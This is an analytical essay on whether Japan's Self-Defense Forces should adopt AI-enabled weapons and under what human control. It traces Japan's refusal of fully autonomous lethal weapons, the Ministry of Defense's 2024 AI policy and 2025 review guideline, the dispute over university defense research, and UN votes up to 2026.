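# Should Japan's Self-Defense Forces adopt AI-enabled weapons, and under what human control?

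## Constitutional limits and Japan's refusal of fully autonomous lethal weapons, to May 2024

The Self-Defense Forces (SDF), founded in 1954, are Japan's armed forces and answer to the Ministry of Defense. The ministry is buying drones and AI command systems for them. The government has said since 2014, in varying words, that Japan does not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement, but it has not backed a treaty banning such weapons. Advocates of a stronger defense want the SDF to adopt AI quickly, critics who appeal to the pacifist constitution object to the programs themselves, and arms-control groups want binding rules on the control a person must keep. "Human involvement" is the government's term, and much of the dispute is about how much of it is required.

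An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or a system that supports one, that uses machine learning to help find, choose or strike a target. The term covers both a drone that picks its own target and software that ranks possible targets for an officer, who then decides.

### Article 9 and the exclusively defense-oriented policy

Article 9 of Japan's 1947 constitution renounces war and bars the country from maintaining "war potential". Successive governments have interpreted the clause as allowing a force no larger than self-defense requires, and this interpretation is the legal basis for the SDF. It also underlies the exclusively defense-oriented policy (senshu boei), under which Japan uses force only after an attack, and only to the minimum needed for self-defense.

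Both rules concern when the state may fight and what kind of force it may keep. Japanese governments have read Article 9 as ruling out intercontinental ballistic missiles, long-range strategic bombers and attack aircraft carriers, on the ground that they serve only to devastate another country. That test does not depend on how a weapon finds its target. An automatic gun that shoots down a missile over Japanese waters can satisfy both rules, and a missile fired at a foreign city can break both even if an officer aims it by hand.

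The policy bears on autonomy in one respect, because someone has to judge that an attack has happened and that the response is the minimum needed. A weapon that opened fire on its own would take over part of that judgment. Politicians have mostly argued on broader grounds. Akimoto (2019), in *International Regulation of “Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems” (LAWS)*, found that members of both ruling and opposition parties in the Diet, Japan's parliament, had spoken against such weapons from 2015 on. Akimoto linked this opposition to Article 9 and to the antimilitarism that followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This is a claim about political culture, and it does not show that the constitution forbids the weapons.

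### Approving an attack and supervising a weapon

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening. States have no binding definition of them. Japan's description, restated in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on emerging technologies* (2024), covers systems that can do this with lethal force once someone has activated them. Japan took the wording from draft articles it proposed in March 2023 with Australia, Canada, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

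A weapon with a human "in the loop" fires only after an operator approves that particular attack. With a human "on the loop", the operator sets limits, supervises the weapon and can intervene, but it attacks unless stopped. With a human "out of the loop", it attacks without approval or supervision.

Phalanx, an American gun that Japanese destroyers also carry, shows why navies accept supervision. It is a ship's last defense against missiles. Its radar searches for fast incoming objects, its computer identifies those that threaten the ship, and in automatic mode it fires without human approval. The crew has only seconds, too little time to approve each burst, but it decides when to switch the gun to automatic and when to stop it. Akimoto lists Phalanx and Aegis, the air-defense system of larger warships, as human-on-the-loop.

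Phalanx comes close to Japan's description of LAWS. It is safe mostly because it aims at missiles, over water, for short periods. Supervising a weapon that searches for people or vehicles in a town would be much harder, even if the operator had the same stop button. Human approval is also vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it.

### Japan's statements in Geneva, 2014 to 2023

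States have discussed these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty of 128 states that took effect in 1983. Its protocols cover particular arms, such as mines or incendiary weapons, and each binds only the states that join it. The members decide by consensus, so a single objection stops a new protocol. They did agree to ban blinding lasers before any army had fielded them. Akimoto cites that ban as a model for a sixth protocol, on LAWS, but says the United States or Russia could use the consensus rule to prevent one.

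Informal talks began in May 2014. According to the Dutch peace organisation PAX (2019), a review conference handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in December 2016, and the group first met in November 2017.

According to Akimoto, Japan's ambassador Toshio Sano told the first meeting that Japan would not develop fully autonomous weapons but would continue researching non-lethal autonomous technology for defense. Sano cited search and surveillance after the Fukushima nuclear accident as an example of the good that robots can do. In April 2016 the delegation said Japan had no plan to develop "robots with humans out of the loop", which might kill indiscriminately. Campaigners visited Tokyo that month, and AAR Japan (2016), an aid organisation, recorded a Japanese official, Nagayoshi, complaining that governments were talking past one another. Some meant armed drones with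 a human on the loop, others meant fully autonomous weapons, and there was no "common ground or understanding".

In the Diet, some of the pressure came from the government's own side. Kuniko Inoguchi of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, a former disarmament ambassador, proposed in December 2017 a sixth CCW protocol to prohibit LAWS. In March 2019, Komeito, then the junior coalition party, asked for a legally non-binding political declaration or code of conduct. The government repeated that it would not build the weapons but declined to support a treaty. Akimoto attributes this reluctance to concern that a ban would hold back civilian robotics and defense technology, and to the alliance with the United States. Satoshi Morimoto, a former defense minister, cited Japan's falling population as a further reason for wanting AI.

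The fullest early account of the policy is a working paper by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Possible outcome of 2019 Group of Governmental Experts and future actions* (March 2019). Japan called "meaningful human control" indispensable for any lethal weapon and gave the example of proper operation by a person who knows enough about the system. It wanted rules only for weapons that are lethal, fully autonomous and without such control, and suggested limiting "lethal" to systems designed to kill people directly. It argued that states would be tempted to evade wider rules for the sake of their own security. It also argued that highly automated systems already in service should remain unrestricted because their design ensured control. Japan itself intended to develop and operate autonomous weapons under meaningful human control.

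Japan's refusal had hardly changed in five years, but its stated plan was now larger than Sano's, having grown from non-lethal research to autonomous weapons under human control. Ambassador Nobushige Takamizawa defended it in Geneva by arguing that such weapons would save labor and reduce collateral damage, according to Associated Press' *In 'Killer Robots' debate, Japan shuns fully automated arms* (2019). A state that risks fewer of its own soldiers may start or escalate a war more readily, and Japan conceded in the working paper that this needed thought.

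Later in 2019 the expert group agreed on eleven Guiding Principles, up from ten the year before. *軍事 AI に関する国際的な議論の動向及び取組みのご紹介*, by the Japanese lawyer 有本 (2025), tabulates them. Under them, international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies in full to every weapon, and people stay responsible for decisions to use weapons. States must review new weapons for legality, assess risks, guard against theft by terrorists, and avoid describing the technology as if it were human. Policy should not hamper peaceful uses, and the CCW is the right forum for the issue. The principle on human-machine interaction allows it to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, so it does not require human involvement at the moment of attack. Although none of the eleven prohibits anything, Takamizawa (2019), in *General exchange of views*, called their adoption an accomplishment and a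 "concrete step forward".

Japan kept to this route. In March 2022 the Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament (2022) supported a proposal to turn already adopted texts into "principles and good practices", and argued that this did not conflict with the aims of countries that wanted regulation. The joint draft articles of 2023 went further, proposing prohibitions on some weapons and limits on others.

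### The working paper of 24 May 2024

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Japan's eight-page response is the most complete statement of its policy from before the Ministry of Defense wrote its own rules.

It first commits Japan not to research, develop or operate any weapon whose use domestic or international law already forbids, a commitment that any state accepting the law of war could make. The principles of humanitarian law that matter most here are distinction (telling civilians from fighters), proportionality (avoiding civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain) and precaution.

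Japan's refusal covers only "autonomous weapon systems with lethal force that operate completely without human involvement", which it has no intention of developing. Its reason is that such systems, "at least in the present moment", have not necessarily reached the stage of ensuring compliance with humanitarian law. A senior official gave Kyodo News the same explanation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan takes stand against fully autonomous lethal weapons, submits policy to UN*. Because this reason depends on the state of the technology, it would weaken as the machines improved, unlike an objection in principle to machines deciding to kill.

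Japan proposed that two classes of weapon "must not be permitted internationally". The first consists of weapons that cause superfluous injury, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. The second consists of lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement, lack "an appropriate level of human judgment", and cannot be run within a responsible chain of command. In 2019 Japan had wanted no rules for weapons outside these classes, but it now accepted limits on their types of target and on the duration, area and scale of their operation. Self-destruction or self-deactivation could be used to impose these limits.

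The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan devoted a section of its paper to human involvement but deliberately kept the requirements loose. Commanders and operators must have enough information about the weapon, be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and act within a responsible chain of command. Their involvement also serves to prevent or correct errors and runaway behavior. The ministry declined to fix an amount of involvement, since what is "meaningful" may vary with the weapon, the way forces use it and future technology. It did not require a person to approve each attack or set a minimum time for doing so. Its wording had also changed from "meaningful human control", the standard of 2019, to "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

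The argument about responsibility is firmer. Japan admitted that humanitarian law does not mention human involvement, but the law places its duties on parties to a conflict and on people, never on machines. If a weapon operates without human involvement, it may be hard to identify the commander or operator responsible for the result, which weakens those duties. People must therefore stay involved, in a chain that lets investigators trace decisions. Japan added that if forces break the law with a system that includes human involvement and can be used lawfully, the violation does not make the weapon itself illegal.

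Japan claimed that autonomy under human control reduces human error, improves compliance with the law and saves manpower, but it offered no trials or figures to support this. The manpower claim is the most plausible, since one person can watch more machines than they could steer. The compliance claim depends on how well a given system recognises its targets, which readers cannot judge from a general policy paper.

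Japan's last request was for "effective rules", which it explicitly said need not be legally binding. Five years earlier it had considered a binding instrument too difficult to achieve "immediately". In 2024 it reasoned that rules work only if they are universal, that universality requires the countries with the most advanced technology, and that those countries will join only by consensus. On this view, codes of conduct, good practices and political declarations could show progress. Japan has a point, because a treaty without the main producers would leave their weapons unrestricted. But consensus also lets those producers veto any rule that would constrain them, and ten years of consensus-based talks had by then produced no binding rule on LAWS. The expert group's mandate ran to the CCW review conference of November 2026.

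### What the refusal leaves permitted

The scope of Japan's refusal depends on the word "completely", because people are involved in every weapon at some stage. Engineers train it, officers choose where to send it, and someone switches it on. Japan itself wrote that human involvement should extend over a weapon's whole life cycle. If a decision to launch counts as human involvement, then a weapon that searches a set area for an hour and strikes what it finds is not completely without it, though the weapon fits Japan's description of LAWS exactly. The refusal would then cover almost nothing that a military would want to build.

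A stricter reading is possible because Japan's standard for using weapons is an appropriate level of judgment by an informed operator, and merely switching a weapon on might not meet it. But the sentence renouncing development does not include that condition. The proposed international ban includes it as one of three features, but the wording leaves unclear whether a weapon must have all three to be banned or whether the second and third merely describe the first.

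Several other kinds of system fall outside the refusal on any reading:

- remotely operated drones whose crew approves every shot;
- supervised defenses such as Phalanx;
- autonomous systems without lethal force, such as unmanned surveillance craft;
- decision-support software, which Japan wanted to keep out of the LAWS talks altogether and discuss as "responsible military use of AI".

The last of these is important because software that proposes targets can shape an attack that a person formally approves. Japan also stated its intentions on development but did not specifically address buying a finished system abroad, although the international ban it called for would also cover use. A statement of intent does not bind later cabinets, but the Ministry of Defense's 2025 Guideline made the refusal a working rule for the ministry's research and development projects.

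### The universities and military research

The dispute over who may do the research behind such systems is older. The Science Council of Japan, which was founded in 1949 and represents the country's scientists, declared in 1950 that scientists would never take part in research for the purpose of war, out of remorse for their part in World War II. It renewed the vow in 1967, after news that the US military had given money to the Physical Society of Japan (The Japan Times, 2017).

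The Ministry of Defense opened a fund for outside research in fiscal 2015. 阿曽沼 (2015), an official of the ministry's Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency, argued in *防衛省によるデュアルユース技術取り込みのための新たな仕組み* that the boundary between civilian and defense technology had blurred and that the ministry needed a way to draw on "dual-use" work, which has both civilian and defense applications. The fund's budget jumped to 11 billion yen in its third year.

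In response, the Science Council of Japan's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) affirmed both earlier vows. The Council objected to the terms of the funding. The agency selects projects likely to help future defense equipment, and its own officials, rather than outside experts, monitor the work. The Council feared pressure on the direction of research and on publication, and wanted more funding for civilian science instead. It asked each university to set up a technical and ethical review of proposals, but did not tell universities to refuse the funding.

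The agency disputes the description. Its guide for applicants, *令和８年度 安全保障技術研究推進制度 公募要領 説明資料* (防衛装備庁, 2026), states that outside academics choose the projects, that usefulness for defense equipment is not among their criteria, and that the agency neither restricts publication nor classifies results. Agency staff advise but may not change a plan against the researcher's will. The assurances on freedom to publish are substantial, but they do not answer the complaint about purpose, since the agency still picks the themes for their promise to defense.

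The figures show a long boycott and its end. They come from the agency, except for the 2026 application numbers, which are from *〈社説〉大学と軍事研究 学問の府の責務手放すな* (2026), an editorial in the Nagano daily Shinano Mainichi (信濃毎日新聞). "Universities" here includes technical colleges and shared research institutes.

| Fiscal year | Budget (billion yen) | All applications | From universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 109 | 58 |
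| 2016 | 0.6 | 44 | 23 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 104 | 22 |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 73 | 12 |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 101 | 9 |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 120 | 9 |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 91 | 12 |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 102 | 11 |
| 2023 | 11.2 | 119 | 23 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 203 | 44 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 340 | 123 |
| 2026 | 12.9 | 560 | 291 |

University applications had already fallen by more than half before the 2017 statement, so the statement cannot explain the whole decline. The recovery also has several causes. In July 2022 the Council's president, Takaaki Kajita, wrote to the science minister that research had become difficult to divide simply into dual-use and other work. Misato Matsuoka of Teikyo University told the South China Morning Post that she considers the Council's line more balanced since 2022, and she connects this change with the rise in applications (cited in Мулько, 2026, *Университеты Японии отбросили табу на военные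 исследования*).

Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi concluded that academia's attitude had "clearly changed", as J-CAST ニュース's *小泉進次郎防衛相、防衛研究への大学応募急増を歓迎 「姿勢は明らかに変わってきた」* (2026) reported. The Shinano Mainichi editorial attributes the change to a shortage of money. State grants to national universities have shrunk since 2004, and Shinshu University, which had barred applications for fear of military use, reversed itself in November 2025 and won three awards. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) cites both financial pressure and shifting attitudes. The agency had also opened the program to more applicants, adding a grant scheme in 2025 and a medical theme in 2026. Medicine alone took 11 of the 47 awards in 2026, according to 俄羅斯衛星通訊社's *日本“軍事研究”資助應徵數激增* (2026), in which the Russian state agency relays a Kyodo report. Some of the new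 applicants may be doctors who previously had no theme to apply under.

Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of the Council's nominees in 2020, and in June 2025 the Diet passed a law making the Council a corporation separate from the state, effective October 2026. The government presented the separation as giving the Council more independence, but critics expect it to have less. The Shinano Mainichi editorial argues that incorporation has given the government room to intervene and weakened the basis for scientists' resistance.

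The fund is a modest source of money for AI research. AI is the first of its 23 themes for 2026 and the control of several drones at once is the fourth, but the fund pays only for basic research, and more than half the awards went to medicine, materials and energy. Its first AI project, in 2018, went to a researcher at Mitsubishi Heavy Industries who studied how very few people could handle problems together with AI. Plans for secure laboratories may matter more. In July 2026 the cabinet decided to build defense research bases at universities and national institutes that can handle secrets, and in a growth strategy the same month it linked defense innovation to the AI and drone warfare of Ukraine and Iran. The Communist Party's daily, Akahata (しんぶん赤旗), objected in its editorial *主張/大学に軍事研究所/学術研究の土台破壊する暴挙* (2026) that secrecy would destroy the free inquiry on which Japanese science has depended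 since the war. The fund's promise of open publication does not answer this objection, because the new bases are meant for work that researchers could not publish.

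## The Ministry of Defense's AI policy and its review of AI weapons, July 2024 to 2025

Until mid-2024, Japan had explained its position on autonomous weapons mainly in papers its diplomats wrote for other governments. The Ministry of Defense, which would decide whether to build such weapons, had no AI policy of its own. It issued one on 2 July 2024, and in June 2025 it added a procedure for reviewing AI weapons during development.

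### The 2024 Basic Policy

In the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara* (2024), Minoru Kihara gave two reasons for the policy: new ways of fighting had appeared, including cyberattacks and AI that helps commanders decide, and Japan's population was shrinking, so the SDF had to use its people more efficiently. The policy itself, *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024), also aims to have the ground, maritime and air forces share data and specialists, as each had built its own information systems. Some official English texts call the document the MOD Artificial Intelligence Strategy.

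The ministry chose seven fields in which to concentrate its use of AI:

- detecting and identifying targets in radar tracks and in satellite and aerial images;
- collecting and analysing information, including material from social media;
- command and control, where AI is to improve targeting and offer commanders possible courses of action;
- logistics, such as forecasting demand for spare parts;
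- unmanned craft, where AI is to steer the vehicle and help determine its actions;
- cybersecurity, including the protection of the AI itself;
- office work.

The list is not a limit, and the ministry encouraged its staff to try AI on other problems.

The policy is fairly specific about what AI cannot do. AI finds regularities in data and applies them to a task that someone has set. It cannot take in a whole situation and identify the problem, and its answers are less reliable without precedent. Its accuracy also drops when the data it encounters in use differ from its training data, which engineers call domain shift. The ministry concluded that AI suits a task if people can define the problem, a correct answer exists, the available techniques can find it, and there is enough good data to learn from. This account fits the image classifiers of 2024 better than later systems. In its Defense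 AI Vision of November 2026, the ministry noted the spread of AI agents that carry out a series of tasks with some authority of their own, according to 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」 完全自律型の致死性兵器は「開発の意図ない」* (2026).

Managing spare parts easily meets the four conditions because years of orders provide the data, but combat meets them poorly. The SDF has never fought a war, an enemy will try to disguise itself, and the ministry admitted that it has far less specialised data than civilian developers. It suggested holding exercises specifically to collect more.

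Under the ministry's AI policy, AI supports human judgment, and those who use it must ensure human involvement. The ministry drew on civilian guidance for this rule, including government guidelines from April 2024 that advise businesses to consider bringing in human judgment at suitable moments. It acknowledged that not everything in those guidelines fits defense. But it did not specify who must be involved, when, or with how much information, so the same rule applies to a clerk checking a translation and an officer checking a target. The policy repeated Japan's refusal to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons and left the details for research and development to a later guideline.

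### Supporters and critics of the policy

Haruka Tomida, a ministry official writing in a personal capacity, welcomed the policy in *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025), published by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. Tomida conceded that Japan was slow, since the United States, Britain and France had issued defense AI policies years earlier, but argued that naming seven fields would help companies understand the ministry's direction. AI weapons in Ukraine and Gaza had prompted debate in the Diet, and Tomida expected the policy's "human-in-the-loop" approach to ease unnecessary worries. That phrase overstates the human control required, since the ministry had required only "involvement" and not approval of each attack.

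Tomida also called reluctance to use AI a strategic disadvantage, because safety concerns "can be reasonably managed". The policy gave no evidence for that claim about safety. It listed errors, bias and misuse as risks but had not yet set out a method for managing them in weapons.

In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*, the security scholar Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026) is more skeptical, accepting the case for AI but finding the plans broad and the progress "modest and incremental". Japan needs more data centers and the electricity to run them, it is short of software engineers, and its bureaucracy resists procedural changes. The more the SDF depends on AI, the more networks it has to defend. Hinata-Yamaguchi also warns that forces able to decide and act faster may cross the threshold to armed conflict more easily, and cites the Soviet warning system that falsely detected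 an American missile attack in 1983. Faster decisions are a main benefit the ministry wants from AI, but its list of risks does not include escalation.

The ministry's own spending-review paper, *ＡＩ導入推進* (2025), still listed how to adopt AI in view of the risks as an open question. The paper covers a budget of 118 million yen for training and for outside advisers, whom the ministry has used since fiscal 2020. Its measures of success include the number of AI projects carried out each year and the improvement in trainees' skills, neither of which would show whether officers were checking the AI's output.

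### How the 2025 Guideline works

The ministry published its *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* on 6 June 2025. Anyone planning or running a project to develop AI-equipped defense systems is supposed to comply with it.

Officials first classify each project by asking whether the AI's output affects a function with destructive capability in the system to which the equipment belongs. If it does not, the project is low-risk, and the office running it assesses its own work at ordinary progress meetings.

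If the output does affect such a function, a committee reviews the concept on legal and policy grounds before the project starts. It applies two requirements, A-1 and A-2, and if the concept fails, the ministry cancels the project. A concept that passes becomes a high-risk project, so "high-risk" in the Guideline describes weapons that the ministry has decided it may develop. High-risk projects then go through a technical review against seven more requirements, B-1 to B-7. For low-risk projects, the same seven serve as a self-assessment checklist.

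| Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|
| A-1 Lawful use | Forces can use the weapon in line with humanitarian law and domestic law |
| A-2 Human involvement | It is not a lethal autonomous weapon that operates completely without human involvement |
| B-1 Human responsibility | The operator can intervene at the right time, and the roles of operator and AI are clear |
| B-2 Operator understanding | Operators can learn how the system behaves, and the design guards against over-reliance |
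| B-3 Fairness | Developers look for harmful bias in the data and the model and reduce it |
| B-4 Verifiability and transparency | Developers record their data, methods and algorithms, and name an accountable person |
| B-5 Reliability and validity | Developers test with several measures and realistic data, and plan for security and maintenance |
| B-6 Safety | A safety mechanism reduces the risk of malfunctions and serious accidents |
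| B-7 Legal compliance | The design helps operators stay within the law and internal regulations |

For A-1 the committee checks whether the concept allows for distinction, proportionality and precaution, and whether it includes measures to avoid unnecessary suffering.

A-2 turns the refusal in the May 2024 working paper into a test and clears up part of the ambiguity in the paper's three-part description of the weapons to be banned. The committee uses a checklist with separate questions on whether the concept allows an appropriate level of human judgment and operation within a responsible chain of command, and whether the project would develop a lethal weapon that operates completely without human involvement. A weapon that someone merely switches on might pass the second question but fail the first. How much judgment is "appropriate" remains undefined.

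Ministry staff with expertise in AI conduct the technical review before the project starts, and again before the ministry approves the design, before testing and before operational use. The requirements contain no numbers, so the reviewers have to decide what error rate is acceptable or how much time an operator needs.

An appendix suggests tools for the checks, mostly open-source software from a collection published by the US Defense Department. One tool for B-2 is a nine-question survey of how much people trust a system. The survey is of limited use against automation bias, because a high score could mean either that operators rely on the AI too much or that the AI deserves their trust. To tell which, reviewers would also need to know how often operators catch the AI's mistakes.

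### Three cases

The Guideline contains no worked examples. The outcomes below are inferences from its wording, and the ministry's reviewers might decide otherwise.

A program that marks satellite images showing warships, for an analyst to examine, is probably low-risk because its output goes to a person and fires nothing. The project office would therefore carry out its own assessment. The classification is less certain if the program also sends the ships' coordinates to a missile unit, because it then depends on where "the system" ends, and the ministry did not define that boundary. The Basic Policy describes a future network linking the equipment of all three services, in which data would pass from sensors to units under a single command. If the whole network counts as one system, much of the software in it would affect something destructive.

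A drone that finds vehicles with its camera and proposes them as targets, while an operator approves each strike, is easier to classify. The AI's output helps determine what the weapon hits, so the legal and policy review applies. The drone should pass A-2 because a person judges every attack. Under A-1, the committee would have to consider whether the software and the operator together can tell a military truck from a civilian one. The drone then counts as high-risk, and B-1 and B-2 cover the quality of the operator's approval. An operator with five seconds and a blurred picture is involved but can hardly exercise much judgment, and the Guideline sets no minimum for time or information. It is also unclear how the ministry would classify a drone whose AI only flies it while the operator aims and fires by hand, since flying brings the weapon within range but does not choose the target.

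The hardest case is a munition that an officer launches toward an area, where it searches for a target and attacks without further approval. It certainly goes to the committee. Whether it satisfies A-1 depends on its use. Distinction may be feasible over open sea against warships of a known type, but it may not be in a town. The officer has chosen the area, the time and the kind of target, and acts within a chain of command. The munition satisfies A-2 if those decisions amount to an appropriate level of judgment, but if the judgment has to concern the particular target, the ministry must cancel the project.

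The Guideline's Japanese original gives some support to the stricter answer. Its phrase for the forbidden weapon literally means one that human involvement "does not reach", and no one can control a munition without a data link after launch. But the same phrase continues with "completely autonomous", and a weapon whose limits an officer set in advance may not be completely autonomous. Press reports made the rule sound clearer than it is. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'... Restrictions on Development of Uncontrollable Weapons*, which cites the Asahi and Yomiuri newspapers, describes the forbidden weapons as those in which AI selects and attacks targets without human intervention, which would include the munition.

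### What the procedure does not cover

The Guideline applies to research and development, from the first concept to the end of development, and in principle to projects that build prototypes. It does not cover finished munitions that the SDF buys abroad. The ministry promises not to introduce any equipment that the law forbids it to use, so a legal check resembling A-1 should still take place for those purchases. But A-2 expresses a policy rather than a legal duty, and the ministry has applied it only to development. The Basic Policy said the ministry would keep studying how to ensure responsible use over a weapon's whole life, including its introduction and operation, but the 2025 Guideline covers only the early part.

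The gap after delivery matters more for AI than for a conventional weapon because the software changes. The Basic Policy describes a cycle in which the SDF collects new data in operation, retrains the model and sends it back to the units. The last technical review comes before operational use, so the model in service a year later may not be the one the reviewers approved. The Japanese text contains a small sign that the drafters had thought of this. The appendix quotes a question under B-5 about the effects of retraining during operation, but the question is worded differently in the official list of criteria and doesn't mention retraining.

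The ministry's definition of AI leaves a further gap because it covers machine learning but excludes software that follows rules written by people. A Phalanx-type automatic gun would fall outside the Guideline if its computer works by fixed rules, even though it can fire without approval. Japan's general refusal would still apply to the gun, but the ministry could not use this procedure to enforce it.

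Japan's Ministry of Defense handles projects already under way case by case, taking their progress into account. *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), a ministry document, lists four AI projects. Two were already running when the Guideline appeared: AI for unmanned aircraft, scheduled for fiscal 2022 to 2027, and a combat-support surface vessel, scheduled for 2024 to 2030. A review meant to decide whether a project may begin came too late for both. The ministry could still apply A-1 and A-2 to them, but it has not committed to doing so.

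A program that recommends targets but controls no weapon may escape the review. Suppose it ranks enemy positions on a screen, and an officer picks one and orders a missile unit to fire. On a literal reading of the classification, the program's output does not affect a destructive function within its own system, so the project is low-risk. The classification's purpose supports this reading, since the ministry wanted to single out equipment that raises the concerns of the LAWS debate, and Japan had argued in 2024 that decision-support software did not belong in that debate. A broader reading is also possible, because the ranked list affects what the missile destroys and the word "affect" does not require direct control.

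If the missile itself contains no machine learning, the Guideline does not apply to it either. Under the literal reading, AI could then play a large part in choosing what to attack, and only the program's developers would have to examine it. They would still have to check for over-reliance under B-2, but they would be reviewing their own work. Oddly, the Guideline would impose stricter review on a drone that waits for an operator's approval than on a program whose recommendations an officer might approve just as mechanically.

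### Who reviews, and the ministry's reasons

The Japan Times identified two weaknesses in the Guideline when it appeared. Ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, which puts their objectivity in doubt, and the reviews depend on how much companies disclose about AI that they regard as intellectual property. The Guideline's text supports both concerns. The committee that reviews A-1 and A-2 includes legal experts, but the ministry's summary shows both the committee and the project office it examines as part of the government. In the technical review, outside specialists give opinions "as necessary" and do not vote. B-4 requires developers to document their data and algorithms but does not state what a company must disclose. The ministry also left the detailed procedures to separate rules, and the Guideline does not require it to publish any decisions.

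Internal review has some value because the committee is separate from the project office, meets before money and careers depend on the project, and can stop the work. Weapons designs are secret, which limits how many outsiders could see them. The ministry could still give cleared outside experts a permanent seat on the committee, or publish how many projects it had reviewed and rejected.

The ministry justifies the design largely by its predictability. In the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025), Gen Nakatani, then the minister, said the Guideline was meant to manage risk across all the ministry's research and development and to let companies know what to expect, which should lead to more AI in defense equipment. Hinata-Yamaguchi adds that the ministry hoped to attract universities and firms that had long been wary of military work, and to assure allies that Japan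 would manage its AI systems properly. The Guideline gives companies some certainty, because a project that breaks the rules should fail before development begins. But that certainty is weakest where a company would most need it, since a firm that wants to build the self-targeting munition cannot tell from A-2 whether the ministry would permit it.

The ministry defends the loose wording by arguing that AI changes quickly and fixed rules may become unsuitable. It calls the Guideline a "living document", to be updated as needed, and allows each project some flexibility in applying it. This is reasonable for the technical requirements, since test methods improve, but it also makes A-2, the central restriction, provisional. The ministry describes A-2 as Japan's "current policy stance" and will consider revising it if international discussions produce new ideas that Japan thinks it should adopt.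 A revision could define human judgment more strictly or allow weapons that A-2 now excludes. Because the Guideline is not a law, the ministry could make either change without a vote in the Diet.

As of early December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have published a second version or the outcome of any review. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it has cancelled a project under A-1 or A-2, or how its reviewers interpret "an appropriate level". The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026) reported that the Defense AI Vision strengthened the general language on human oversight. But according to 日本時事新聞, the vision left the legality and responsible use of AI-equipped weapons to the "related rules".

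## Japan and the campaign for a treaty, 2023 to November 2026

The Ministry of Defense has said it may revise requirement A-2, the 2025 Guideline's bar on fully autonomous lethal weapons, if international discussions produce ideas worth adopting. Since 2023 states have held those discussions mainly at the UN General Assembly in New York and among members of the CCW in Geneva. The General Assembly passes non-binding resolutions by majority vote. CCW members can write a binding protocol, but any member can block it. Japan has taken part in both forums while asking for non-binding rules.

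### Japan's votes in New York

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which includes every member state, votes on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does. On 1 November 2023, it voted for the first time on a resolution about autonomous weapons, which Austria had introduced. Less than a month earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had called on states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026. Japan voted for the resolution as a whole and for each of the eleven paragraphs that went to a separate vote, according to the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023).

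The committee has passed a resolution every year since. The later totals below come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), and 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
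|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York in 2025, open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | CCW members to complete the elements of an instrument |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | CCW members to move on to negotiating an instrument |

These accounts give vote totals for 2024 to 2026 but not Japan's own vote. Only the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against the resolution of 29 October 2026, so Japan did not vote against it. China abstained. Japan gave no individual explanation of its vote in 2025, but Reaching Critical Will lists a joint explanation that Britain delivered for a group of states, which may have included Japan.

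Voting for these resolutions is a much smaller step than supporting a ban. In 2023 the United States voted yes but told the committee that the time was "not right" to negotiate a binding instrument. It thought the Secretary-General's report could help the experts in Geneva, and it called the draft articles it had written with Japan and others the best way forward. South Korea, which had also helped write those articles, voted yes too but warned against setting "an arbitrary deadline". Japan could vote yes on the same reasoning, because the resolution requested a report and left the question of a treaty open.

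The later texts came closer to a treaty but did not commit to one. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that the 2025 resolution asked CCW members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so a government that wants only a declaration can support negotiations on an instrument and argue about its legal force later.

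The size of the majority therefore overstates support for a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) counted 58 submissions from states and groups of states, of which 35 clearly supported negotiating a binding instrument. The campaign's own count in November 2026 was 98 states (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), compared with the 163 that had voted yes in New York three weeks earlier.

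Some states that want a treaty would put much the same rules in it as Japan has proposed. Luxembourg's submission, printed in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law or that operate completely outside human control, and regulate the rest. Japan's May 2024 paper has nearly the same two tiers, but Luxembourg wants them in a CCW protocol. Several other states went further than Japan on substance, insisting that human input counts only if it materially affects how the weapon selects or attacks its target. Merely switching a weapon on would not meet that standard.

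### The non-binding route

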